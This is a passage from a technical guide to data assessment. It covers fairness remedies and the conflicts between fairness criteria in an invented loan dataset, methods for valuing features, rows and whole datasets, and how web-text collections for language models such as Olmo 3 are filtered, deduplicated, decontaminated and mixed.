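P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

For a default in group B, this is 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.036. The four weights are:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
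|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Group B | 1.10 | 0.56 |

After weighting, the default rate is 10% in both groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the rates differed. If staff wrongly recorded members of group B as defaulters, the weights partly correct the mistake. If the labels are right, the model will tend to underestimate the risk for group B, and the lender will make loans that some of those borrowers can't repay.

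*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of balancing can fail even when the labels are correct. In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as small or large. Each image also had a strip of red or blue noise, representing a group, whose colour was usually linked to the answer. Balancing the data across colours and answers there cut the gap in error rates between the colours from 0.539 to 0.018, and raised accuracy on images where colour and answer were not linked from 72% to 88%.

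In another version, the colour depended on both the group and the answer, so it still partly predicted the answer after balancing. The gap was 0.554, and accuracy for the worst-served group was zero. A borrower's postcode could cause the same problem if it reflects both group and wealth. Balancing changes how often things occur together in the data but not the process that links them, so the lender needs some idea of that process before choosing a remedy.

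Other methods, such as the disparate impact remover, change the features. It moves each group's values towards a common distribution while keeping the order within the group, as *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) explains. At full strength, it would give the middle earners in groups A and B the same recorded income. According to *The more the merrier*, this greatly reduces a model's ability to predict, although a setting between 0 and 1 lets the user apply only part of the change.

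In *FairPlay* (2025), groups of users negotiated changes to a dataset. Models trained on the changed data scored between 0.04 and 3.21 on a measure of unequal treatment of individuals, down from 22.11, but their accuracy also fell. The fairness score means little without the accuracy, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also treat individuals equally.

Such repairs have a mathematical limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states that if the groups' outcome rates differ, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes all ability to predict the outcome. In the loan file, for example, suppose that in both groups a share *r* of repayers and a share *d* of defaulters have a high income. Then the share of people with a high income is 0.92*r* + 0.08*d* in group A and 0.82*r* + 0.18*d* in group B. These are equal only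 if *r* = *d*, and then income doesn't help to predict default.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

The same gap in outcome rates forces a choice between definitions of a fair model. Suppose the model flags some applicants as likely to default. One could reasonably ask that a flag be equally reliable in both groups, that the model catch the same share of defaulters in each, and that it wrongly flag the same share of good borrowers in each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents an identity, published by Chouldechova in 2017, that connects these quantities for any classifier:

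FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's default rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who default, FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR is the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* is not, FPR has to differ. In the invented loan file, a model that catches 60% of defaulters in each group and is right about half of the people it flags gives these results:

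| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 640 | 360 |
| Defaulters flagged | 384 | 216 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 384 | 216 |
| Share of good borrowers flagged | 5.2% | 13.2% |

A good borrower in group B has a 13.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, about two and a half times the chance in group A. The lender could lower this to group A's 5.2% and keep flags equally reliable in both groups, but the model would then catch only 24% of group B's defaulters. If the lender instead made both error rates (good borrowers flagged and defaulters missed) the same in each group, flags would be correct 72% of the time in group B and 50% in group A.

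The criteria conflict unless the groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proves this for a related set of criteria that apply to scores, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) summarizes the general result as "you can't have it all". Reweighing doesn't resolve the conflict for the lender. The weights make the default rates equal in the training data, but the conflict arises among the people the model is used on, and their default rates don't change.

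*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly avoids the problem by separating the score from the decision. The scores can mean the same thing in both groups while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. Everyone faces the same cut-off, so the developer has to construct the scores to meet both conditions. A flag would still be less reliable in group A than in group B, because Chouldechova's identity applies to the decisions.

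These criteria all depend on a model's predictions, so no one can check before training whether the model will meet them. But the lender can already tell from default rates of 8% and 18% that it can't meet all of them, so it should choose now which to meet and record the choice in the statement of use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that the right choice depends on how the predictions are used. Equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only leads to further checks, and equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone. When a person uses the score to make a decision, a given score has to mean the same thing for everyone.

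The lender's model is of this last kind, because a loan officer sees the estimate. In each group, therefore, 15% of the borrowers with an estimated risk of 15% should default. The lender should still report, as far as it can find out, how many good borrowers in each group its officers turn away. It also needs to keep the group column for testing, even if the model never uses it.

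## Measuring what the data add to a model (value)

The loan file could pass every earlier check and still be of little use for predicting default. The last check measures how much the data improve a model. An assessor can measure this for a feature, a row or a whole dataset, and the results can differ widely. For example, removing any one of the lender's 5,880 training loans would hardly change the model, even though the lender could not train it without the dataset.

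### Features

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [p(*x*, *y*) ÷ (p(*x*) × p(*y*))]

The sum covers every combination of a feature value *x* and a label *y*, and the result is in bits. When 10% of loans default, the uncertainty about one loan's outcome is 0.469 bits. Knowing whether the borrower belongs to group A or B reduces it to 0.458 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.011 bits, or about 2% of the original uncertainty.

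A leaked feature can look the most valuable. Suppose staff sent more than three payment reminders to every borrower who defaulted and to nobody else. The number of reminders then removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about default, but the lender has sent no reminders when someone applies. Default is hard to predict, so the assessor should treat any feature with a near-perfect score as a probable leak and find out when staff record it. The `loan_id` column also gets the maximum score because each value belongs to one loan with one outcome, but it is useless for predicting whether the next applicant will default.

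Mutual information scores each feature separately, so it misses overlap between features and any predictive value that comes from combining them. Annual income and monthly income get the same score, although the second adds nothing to the first. Loan size and income may each be weak predictors of default even when their ratio is a strong one. The survey by Hiniduma and colleagues includes a correlation-based method that scores whole sets of features and penalises overlap. Another method in the survey drops features that hardly vary. That is risky in lending, because a record of bankruptcy could be the best predictor of default even if only 1% of borrowers have one.

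Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among its contributors. When the contributors are a model's features, the result is a single prediction. If the average estimated risk is 10% and the model gives one applicant 25%, the method divides the extra 15 points among income, loan term and the other features. It goes through the features in every possible order, measures how much the estimate changes as each one becomes known, and averages the changes for each feature. A feature's importance is the average size of its share across many applicants.

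To calculate this importance, AIDRIN removes incomplete rows, duplicates and outliers, then automatically trains a random forest. In the loan file, the removal step would delete the 600 rows with blank incomes but probably keep the 400 false zeros. Hiniduma and colleagues warn that the results depend on how well the user has cleaned the data. They did not try to make the forest as accurate as possible, and a different model might rely on other features. Shapley importance measures how much a model uses a feature, not whether the feature makes the model more accurate, and a leaked feature will again rank first. To find out whether a column improves accuracy, the lender has to retrain the model without it.

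### Four ways to value a row

Let *N* be the full training set of *n* rows, and let V(*S*) be the performance, on validation data, of a model trained on the subset *S*. *Leave-one-out* compares the full set with the set that lacks row *i*:

value of *i* = V(*N*) − V(*N* without *i*)

*Data Shapley* adds the row to every possible subset of the other rows:

value of *i* = (1/*n*) × Σ [V(*S* with *i*) − V(*S*)] ÷ C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

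Here |*S*| is the number of rows in *S*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula averages the effect of adding the row over all subsets of each size, then averages across the sizes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair basis for paying people for their data. They set three conditions: a row that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable rows get the same value, and when an overall score is the sum of several scores, a row's value is the sum of its values for those scores. Data Shapley meets all three, and its values sum to the total gain from training.

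*Data Banzhaf*, which Wang and Jia (2022) proposed, gives every subset equal weight:

value of *i* = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [V(*S* with *i*) − V(*S*)]

Data Shapley is the only method that meets Ghorbani and Zou's three conditions and always gives values that sum to the total gain. Leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf also meet the conditions, but their values do not always sum to the total gain.

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a row without retraining. They use the gradient of the loss, which is how the model's error changes as each parameter changes. They also use the Hessian *H*, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. Removing row *i* changes the loss on a test case by about

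(1/*n*) × ∇L(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*i*)

A positive score means the row was helping the model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures the loss against the model's own prediction instead of the true label. A positive score then means the row made the model more confident in its prediction, whether or not it was right.

### A three-row example

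Suppose the lender has only three training loans. Loans *a* and *b* are from similar borrowers, and *c* has a wrong label. These invented figures give the accuracy for each possible training set:

| None | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The next table gives the effect of adding *a* or *c* to each set of other rows. The figures for *b* are the same as for *a*.

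| | Row a | Row c |
|---|---|---|
| Added to nothing | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Added to one row | 0.02 (to b) or 0.22 (to c) | −0.08 (to a or b) |
| Added to both other rows | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| **Data Shapley** | 0.133 | −0.067 |
| **Data Banzhaf** | 0.13 | −0.07 |

For row *a*, Data Shapley averages 0.20, 0.12 (the mean of 0.02 and 0.22) and 0.08. Data Banzhaf averages the four separate effects.

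Leave-one-out gives *a* a low value because the model can still learn much the same thing from *b*. Removing both would lower accuracy by 0.30, from 0.70 to 0.40, but their leave-one-out values add up to only 0.16. Data Shapley also counts the cases without *b*, in which adding *a* raises accuracy by at least 0.20. Likewise, *c* does little harm when *a* and *b* are both present to outweigh it, but more when either is missing. The three Shapley values sum to 0.20, the total gain over guessing, while the leave-one-out values sum to 0.14.

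In a larger file, two identical records could each have a leave-one-out value of zero. If the lender deleted both for that reason, it might lose its only examples of that kind of borrower.

### What the methods cost

Leave-one-out takes one training run per row plus one for the full set, or 5,881 runs for the lender. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require a model for every subset, or 8 models for three rows and more than a million for 20. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed several faster approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou's approximation adds the rows one at a time in random order and averages each row's effect over many such orders. Once performance is close to that of the full set, it counts the effects of the remaining rows in that order as zero. Without this early stop, 300 orders of 5,880 loans would take almost 1.8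 million training runs.

Data Banzhaf takes less computation to estimate. The lender can train models on random subsets of the loans, giving each loan a 50% chance of inclusion. A loan's estimated value is the average performance of the models trained with it minus the average performance of those trained without it. Every model contributes to every loan's estimate, so the number of models needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of loans.

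Influence functions need only one trained model. They use the model's Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid writing it out by calculating only its products with vectors. The theory suits models such as logistic regression but does not hold for neural networks, though Koh and Liang found that the estimates could still be informative. The estimates are also less reliable for groups of rows. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the model too much for a simple approximation. For linear models, their more complex formula gave estimates closer to the true effects.

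### How well the methods find good and bad rows

Researchers often test these methods on data they have damaged on purpose, so they know which rows are bad. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared 11 methods on nine datasets, using 1,000 training rows and mostly logistic regression. They flipped labels or added noise to features and checked whether the damaged rows got low values. In two further tests, with 20% of labels flipped, they removed the highest-valued rows first or added the lowest-valued rows first, retraining each time. A good method should make accuracy fall quickly in the removal test and stay low for longer in the addition test. The table gives their ratings for six methods, compared with assigning values at random.

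| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No better | No better | Better | Better |
| Data Shapley | Better | Better | Much better | Much better |
| Data Banzhaf | No better | No better | Better | Better |
| Influence functions | No better | No better | Better | Better |
| Data-OOB | Much better | Better | No better | Much better |
| LAVA | No better | Much better | Better | Better |

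Data-OOB trains many models on random samples and compares each row's label with the predictions of models that did not train on it, much as confident learning does. On one dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB found the flipped labels with an F1 score of 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random values. But it was often worse than random at finding the most helpful rows. LAVA compares the training and validation data without training a model. The benchmark estimated influence by training 1,000 models, so its ratings may not apply to the gradient formula above.

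A lender looking for wrong labels should start with Data-OOB or confident learning. To find the loan records that most help its model, it should consider Data Shapley. Either task will need separate software, because none of the three readiness packages that Panta and colleagues reviewed measures the influence of individual rows.

**Random seeds.** Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. They calculated the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if two runs rank the images in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for Data Banzhaf.

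Leave-one-out is unstable because it subtracts two almost equal performance figures, and the noise can easily be larger than the difference. Data Banzhaf averages a row's contribution over all subsets of the other rows, so no single noisy figure matters much. But most of those subsets contain about half the rows, so it mainly measures what a row would add to a training set half the size of the full one.

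A stable ranking can still be a poor one. When Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the CIFAR10 labels and flagged the 10% of images with the lowest Banzhaf values, only 22% of the flagged images had wrong labels, compared with the 10% expected from random flagging. Data Shapley found more of the wrong labels than Data Banzhaf on four of the 13 datasets. Choosing training rows in proportion to their Banzhaf values raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

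Panta and colleagues require assessors to record the random seed. This lets others reproduce a ranking, but another seed might have produced a completely different one. The lender should repeat the valuation with several seeds and ignore differences that change from run to run.

### When Data Shapley does no better than chance

Shrinking a dataset by keeping the rows with the highest Shapley values can fail. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using an example with three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each owner has data from a different source, so any two owners cover two thirds of the validation set. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and owner 3 has data from C. Owners 1 and 2 together cover two thirds of the validation set, but owners 1 and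 3 cover all of it.

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so a buyer who can afford two datasets can't tell from the values which pair to choose. Wang and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about how performance depends on the data, no rule based on Shapley values alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, but real data may not resemble that case. If replacing a bad row with a clean one never makes the model worse, Data Shapley ranks the clean rows first. In the experiments, it chose much better subsets than random selection when many labels were wrong, but did about as well on clean data. Benchmarks with flipped labels, such as the removal and addition tests in OpenDataVal, therefore probably overstate how useful Data Shapley would be for an already cleaned file.

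Data Shapley can do worse than random selection, as Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* The highest-ranked rows may duplicate one another or all belong to one class. The lender could end up with only repaid loans, and a model trained on them could not learn to recognise default.

Their remedy, NASH, calculates each row's Shapley value separately for every validation case. It then chooses rows one at a time, giving less and less credit for helping with cases that the chosen rows already cover. This takes little extra computing because the ordinary method already tests every model on all the validation cases. NASH outperformed Data Shapley and random selection in their experiments, which included fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model. The main comparisons use validation accuracy, so the lender should confirm any gain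 on loans not used in the selection.

### Attribution in large language models

With large language models, researchers mostly attempt data attribution, which means tracing individual outputs back to training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes methods that approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients or follow the model through training. Other methods, including one that Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, retrain models on random subsets of the training data.

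Checking such estimates takes a lot of computation, even for a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 individual examples on GPT2-small. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with a different example left out of each, 2,550 training runs in total. Testing the removal of a group of examples takes less computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports removing the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retraining from scratch. This raised the loss on the generated text more than removing examples chosen by keyword search or by two other methods. The check covered only four pieces of text, so it is a weak basis for choosing a method.

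Other tests use invented facts, so that researchers know which documents the model learned them from. In *DataDignity* (2026), a model trains further on made-up encyclopaedia articles and then answers questions about them. The attribution method has to find the article behind each answer among similar decoys. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varies how many documents state each fact, which recreates the problem of rows *a* and *b* on a larger scale. If ten documents state a fact, removing one may change nothing, even though the model could not have learned the fact if all ten were missing.

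Tracing a model's answer to its source helps to give credit or find an error, but it doesn't measure how much that source improved the model overall, which is what a data buyer wants to know.

### Whole datasets

A developer can answer that question directly by ablation, which means training the same model with and without the data and comparing the results. Language model developers do this when choosing web text. Suppose a credit bureau offers the lender a score for each past borrower, dated to the day of the application. The lender trains five models with the scores and five without, and the average AUC on the validation set is 0.765 with them and 0.750 without. The gap is several times the typical effect of changing the seed in Roth's experiments, so training noise is unlikely to explain it.

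The gap could still be due to the choice of validation loans, because only about 196 of them are defaults. The lender can check this by drawing a new set of the same size from those loans 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap each time. If the gap nearly always stays above zero, the scores probably help. The lender then has to decide whether the extra defaults it would avoid would cost more than the bureau's fee.

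A learning curve measures the value of more data of the same kind. Tian and colleagues give two formulas that often fit such curves, where *m* is the number of rows and *u*, *α* and *β* are constants:

performance ≈ *u* − *α* × exp(−*βm*)  or  performance ≈ *u* − *α* × *m*^(−*β*)

The lender's invented curve, which rose from an AUC of 0.68 with 735 loans to 0.75 with 5,880, follows the second formula with AUC = 0.76 − 58.8/*m*. Adding 1,000 loans to the 5,880 would raise the AUC by only about 0.0015, while adding 1,000 to the 735 would raise it by 0.046, about 30 times as much.

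Shapley values can also divide credit among whole sources, which takes much less computation than valuing individual rows. If the lender has five branches, there are only 32 subsets, so it can calculate the values exactly. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres and found that Nottingham's had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients who developed the disease were not significantly older than the rest. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that such differences explain the negative value. The Nottingham records may still be accurate, and a model meant for Nottingham might need them.

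Another problem with paying sellers by Shapley value is that they might duplicate or alter their data to earn more, as Jiang and colleagues warn. Suppose two sellers have identical data that raise accuracy by 0.20, whether the buyer uses one copy or both. Each seller earns credit for 0.10. If the first seller lists a second copy under another name, each of the three copies earns 0.067, and that seller's total rises to 0.133. Buyers should remove duplicates across sellers before calculating payments.

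The value of data also depends on the model, the task and the validation data. Ghorbani and Zou note that a patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, and that its value may change if the task is to predict the age at which heart disease begins instead of whether it occurs. If 80% of the lender's validation loans are from group A, loans that help the model with group B will look less valuable than they would in the lender's actual market.

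For these reasons, a publisher can't by itself certify the value of its data. It can publish a learning curve or an ablation for a named model and task, along with the code, so that others can judge how closely their own use resembles the one tested. A buyer should still ask for a random sample and test it alongside their existing data before paying for the rest.

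## Assessing large text collections for language models

Unlike the loan file, a collection of web text has no fixed columns, no separate labels to check and no stated use. A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so the text serves as its own label, and a second labeller has no basis for marking it wrong. Completeness is hard to define because there is no list of pages that should be included. The importance of a fault is also hard to judge because the same model will write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts.

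Text collections for language models are too large for anyone to read in full. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, began with 252.6 billion documents, which would take one person about 8,000 years to read at one second per document. Permission is just as hard to determine for each page, which is partly why copyright disputes over training data are so difficult. Assessors therefore examine the rules used to select the text, sample what those rules remove, and test whether models trained on the resulting collection improve.

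### Why older text metrics say little

For text, Hiniduma and colleagues list measures of lexical diversity, term importance, readability, topic coherence and bias. Hiniduma and colleagues trace two of these, lexical diversity and term importance, to papers from 1957. The best-known readability score, by Rudolf Flesch, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Lexical diversity, in its simplest form, is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. It does not depend on word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence of an encyclopaedia would leave the score unchanged but make the text nearly worthless for training. A list of product names can also score higher than a mathematical proof, because the proof has to keep using the same terms.

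These measures can still catch extreme cases. A page with almost no lexical diversity probably repeats one phrase, and modern pipelines have filters for that. But for ordinary prose, a developer can't tell from the score whether a model would learn anything from the text.

### Extraction and language

Two collections from 2024, FineWeb and DataComp-LM, set the pattern for current practice. Both start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), DataComp-LM's main dataset was built by applying heuristic filters, removing duplicates and using a quality classifier, and an educational version of FineWeb was built in much the same way with a classifier for educational value. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

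Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is a more recent case with unusually full documentation. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of web documents left after each step:

| Step | Removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 85% of documents | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
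| Near-copies | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 67% of documents | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the final training mix.

Extraction separates the text of a page from its menus, adverts and code. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) explains that the developers of a Turkish model rejected Common Crawl's ready-made text because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate. The choice of extraction program also affects how much text survives later filters. *AICC* (2025) describes running two programs on the same pages and then applying identical filters. A program based on a language model left 372 billion tokens, 17% more than the 317 billion from Trafilatura, a common rule-based program. Because more text isn't necessarily better, the plan also included training models on both versions.

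Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched. An assessor should therefore check what the crawl covers before looking at the filters.

The length filter made the largest single cut in Olmo 3's pipeline, removing 40% of the starting pool as too short or too long. The language filter removed only 2.4%, but it ran after other filters had already removed most of the documents, so this figure doesn't show how many of the original pages were in English. The order of these filters doesn't affect which documents survive, but it does affect how many each filter removes, so the removal rates of single filters aren't comparable across pipelines that ran them in different orders.

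The language filter kept a page if a small classifier gave English a score of at least 0.65. Pages that mix languages or use very nonstandard spellings are the most likely to fall below such a threshold. The whole filtering stage cost about $11,300 in rented computing, so a developer who doubts a rule can afford to rerun the stage.

### Removing copies

Exact copies have the same hash, so a program can easily find them and keep only one. Finding near-copies, such as the same news article under two different headers, requires a measure of similarity, usually Jaccard similarity. To compute it, the program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens (5-grams), and divides the number of 5-grams that two documents share by the number that occur in either.

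Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take far too long. MinHash avoids this in four steps:

1. Apply a hash function, which turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number for each document.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions. For each one, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.
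3. Divide the resulting numbers into *b* bands of *r* numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as possible copies if they match on every number in at least one band.

If the similarity is *J*, the chance of flagging a pair is 1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ. Olmo 3 used 26 bands of 11 for web pages, and MoganBert-TR used 14 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of a flag:

| Similarity | 26 bands of 11 | 14 bands of 8 |
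|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

"Deduplicated" means different things in different collections. After flagging possible duplicates, the Olmo 3 pipeline calculated the actual similarity within most groups of flagged documents and kept the most recent version. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead follows MinHash with a check based on edit distance, and its developers accept that some documents are wrongly removed because the method is faster.

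Even Olmo 3's careful procedure probably left many near-copies behind. The developers split the documents into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If they assigned documents at random, two near-copies had only a 1-in-32 chance of being in the same part, and about 32 copies of a page with 1,000 near-copies could remain. The reported 23% includes only what the search removed, so it is probably lower than the true share of near-copies in the collection.

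Combining collections can reintroduce duplicates. OPEN-1B was trained on both DataComp-LM's dataset and the educational part of FineWeb, which come from the same archive, and the overlap between them was not removed.

Developers disagree about whether to use the number of copies of a document as a sign of its quality. A page that many sites reproduce may be good, so *K2-V2* (2025) kept one copy of each document and repeated it in training according to how many had been found. A document with two to five copies counted three times, and one with over 1,000 counted ten times. But spam and legal notices are also widely copied, and the weights came from rules of thumb and small preliminary experiments. Olmo 3's developers acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, but they discarded it and used a classifier to choose what to repeat.

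### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages, then scores every document. For Olmo 3, the good examples were questions with plain explanations from the forum ELI5, plus three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a document resembles a helpful explanation.

The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them by quality within each topic, so that sports pages were not ranked against physics pages. They then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one illustration, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. In an experiment that selected 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% gave better results than taking the top quarter once. However, the topic classifier's precision was 76% on a held-out sample,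 so about a quarter of pages may be ranked in the wrong topic.

A filter of this kind can also remove the writing of whole communities. Few pages in a regional dialect resemble a chatbot's explanation, however good they are, and ranking pages within topics does not protect them. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the banned-word list for C4, an older web collection, removed text in African American English several times as often as text in white-aligned English, along with many harmless pages that mentioned gay people. The list was a cruder tool than a classifier, so those rates don't apply to Olmo 3. An assessor can still check for the same problem by collecting pages whose dialect or community is known, running them through the filters and comparing the shares that pass. If 30% of ordinary forum posts pass but only 10% of those in a dialect do, the developer should read a sample of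 the rejected posts before deciding that they were worse.

### Removing test questions

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, are often on the web, so their questions can end up in the training text. Developers check for this problem, called contamination, by searching the training text for long passages that also appear in the tests. Beam's rule is to remove a document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens) in any test item. A question of 42 tokens has 30 13-grams, so a document that copies 21 tokens in a row contains nine of them, or 30%, and is removed. A paraphrase or translation that never repeats 13 tokens in a row is not removed.

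Olmo 3's developers searched for test questions only in the data for the later stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. The 5.9 trillion tokens of the main stage may therefore still contain test questions. The developers found complete test or validation sets in the later data, many of them in existing datasets that others had built from benchmarks. The first version of their search missed one benchmark altogether because of a processing error.

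To measure the effect of contamination, *Olmo 3* compares a model trained on the cleaned data with one trained on the contaminated data. Cleaning substantially lowered scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading tests, and on the mathematics test Minerva. But the model trained on cleaned data did slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though the whole test had leaked into the contaminated data. The leak may not have helped because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. A lower score after cleaning isn't always evidence of memorising, because cleaning also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples, which were legitimate training material.

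Searching for copied text does not detect training problems that closely imitate a benchmark without copying it. One model's developers took 7,500 training problems from the MATH benchmark and generated 100 similar ones for each. A short training run on these raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points. It also raised the score on GSM8K, another math benchmark, by 13.9 points, so the model probably learned some general skill, but its MATH score no longer shows how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of problems. The developers also kept four benchmarks out of development until release, which is a better safeguard than searching alone.

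### Mixing sources and testing with small models

Developers next decide how much of each source to use. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main stage, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%, with smaller sources making up the rest. The PDFs went through a separate pipeline, which cut 238 million files to 108 million and searched for private information. Removing every document that contained a name and an employer would delete most research papers, so the developers considered whether a document was of a type meant for publication.

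To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models (30 million parameters), each on a different mix. By their rule of thumb, 24 topics would need about 120 models. They then fitted a formula that predicts performance on each task from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average across tasks, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

Small models often do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so the developers instead measured bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct answer. Lower is better. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen web mix lowered bits per byte by 0.056 on average compared with the natural proportions. Scores were worse on 13 of 54 tasks, but none by more than 0.035.

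The best mix depends on what the developer tests. In Olmo 3's second stage, the developers trained on two deliberately lopsided mixes and compared them with their final choice:

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Non-science multiple choice | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, no mathematics or code | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
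| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The choice of benchmarks serves as the statement of the data's intended use. A developer who wanted only a coding model would reject the final mix.

Comparing datasets by training small models on them assumes that the datasets would rank in the same order for large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. In its experiments, a slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, reversed the ranking of two datasets. A developer who tests every dataset at the same learning rate may therefore pick the one that suits that rate. The paper's remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate.

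Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, reports a more encouraging result, in which a trend fitted to four models of up to 1.4 billion parameters predicted the benchmark average of a 2.7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 points. But this prediction covered one recipe, at about twice the size of the largest fitted model. Choosing Olmo 3's mix meant comparing many recipes at 30 million parameters and trusting the result at 32 billion, about 1,000 times the size. Even within Olmo 3's own training, the optimised proportions of web topics were no better than the natural ones in the second stage. It is sensible to repeat the comparison of the best few datasets at two or three larger sizes, with settings tuned for each size, and to distrust any ranking that changes.

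To assess a single new source, Olmo 3's developers used an ablation that took less compute. They continued training an existing model on 5 billion tokens each from the source and the web, and compared it with a model given 10 billion web tokens instead. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2.

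### Machine-written and poisoned text

A growing share of new web pages is machine-written, and detectors are not reliable enough to remove it all. Machine-written text is not always bad for training. About 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage came from sources its developers labeled synthetic. The developers knew where that text came from and tested most of it. For one source, they used programs to check the answers. They kept only one of the five kinds of synthetic text they tried from the Nemotron collection, because the other four did worse than natural text.

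Unlabelled machine-generated text from the web has had no such tests. It may repeat a model's errors in thousands of different wordings, which a search for near-copies won't catch. A quality classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's was, might even favour it. Researchers have shown that rare content tends to disappear when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output, though keeping enough human text in the mix reduces the problem. Publishing the crawl date of each page would at least let later developers compare text from before and after chatbots became common.

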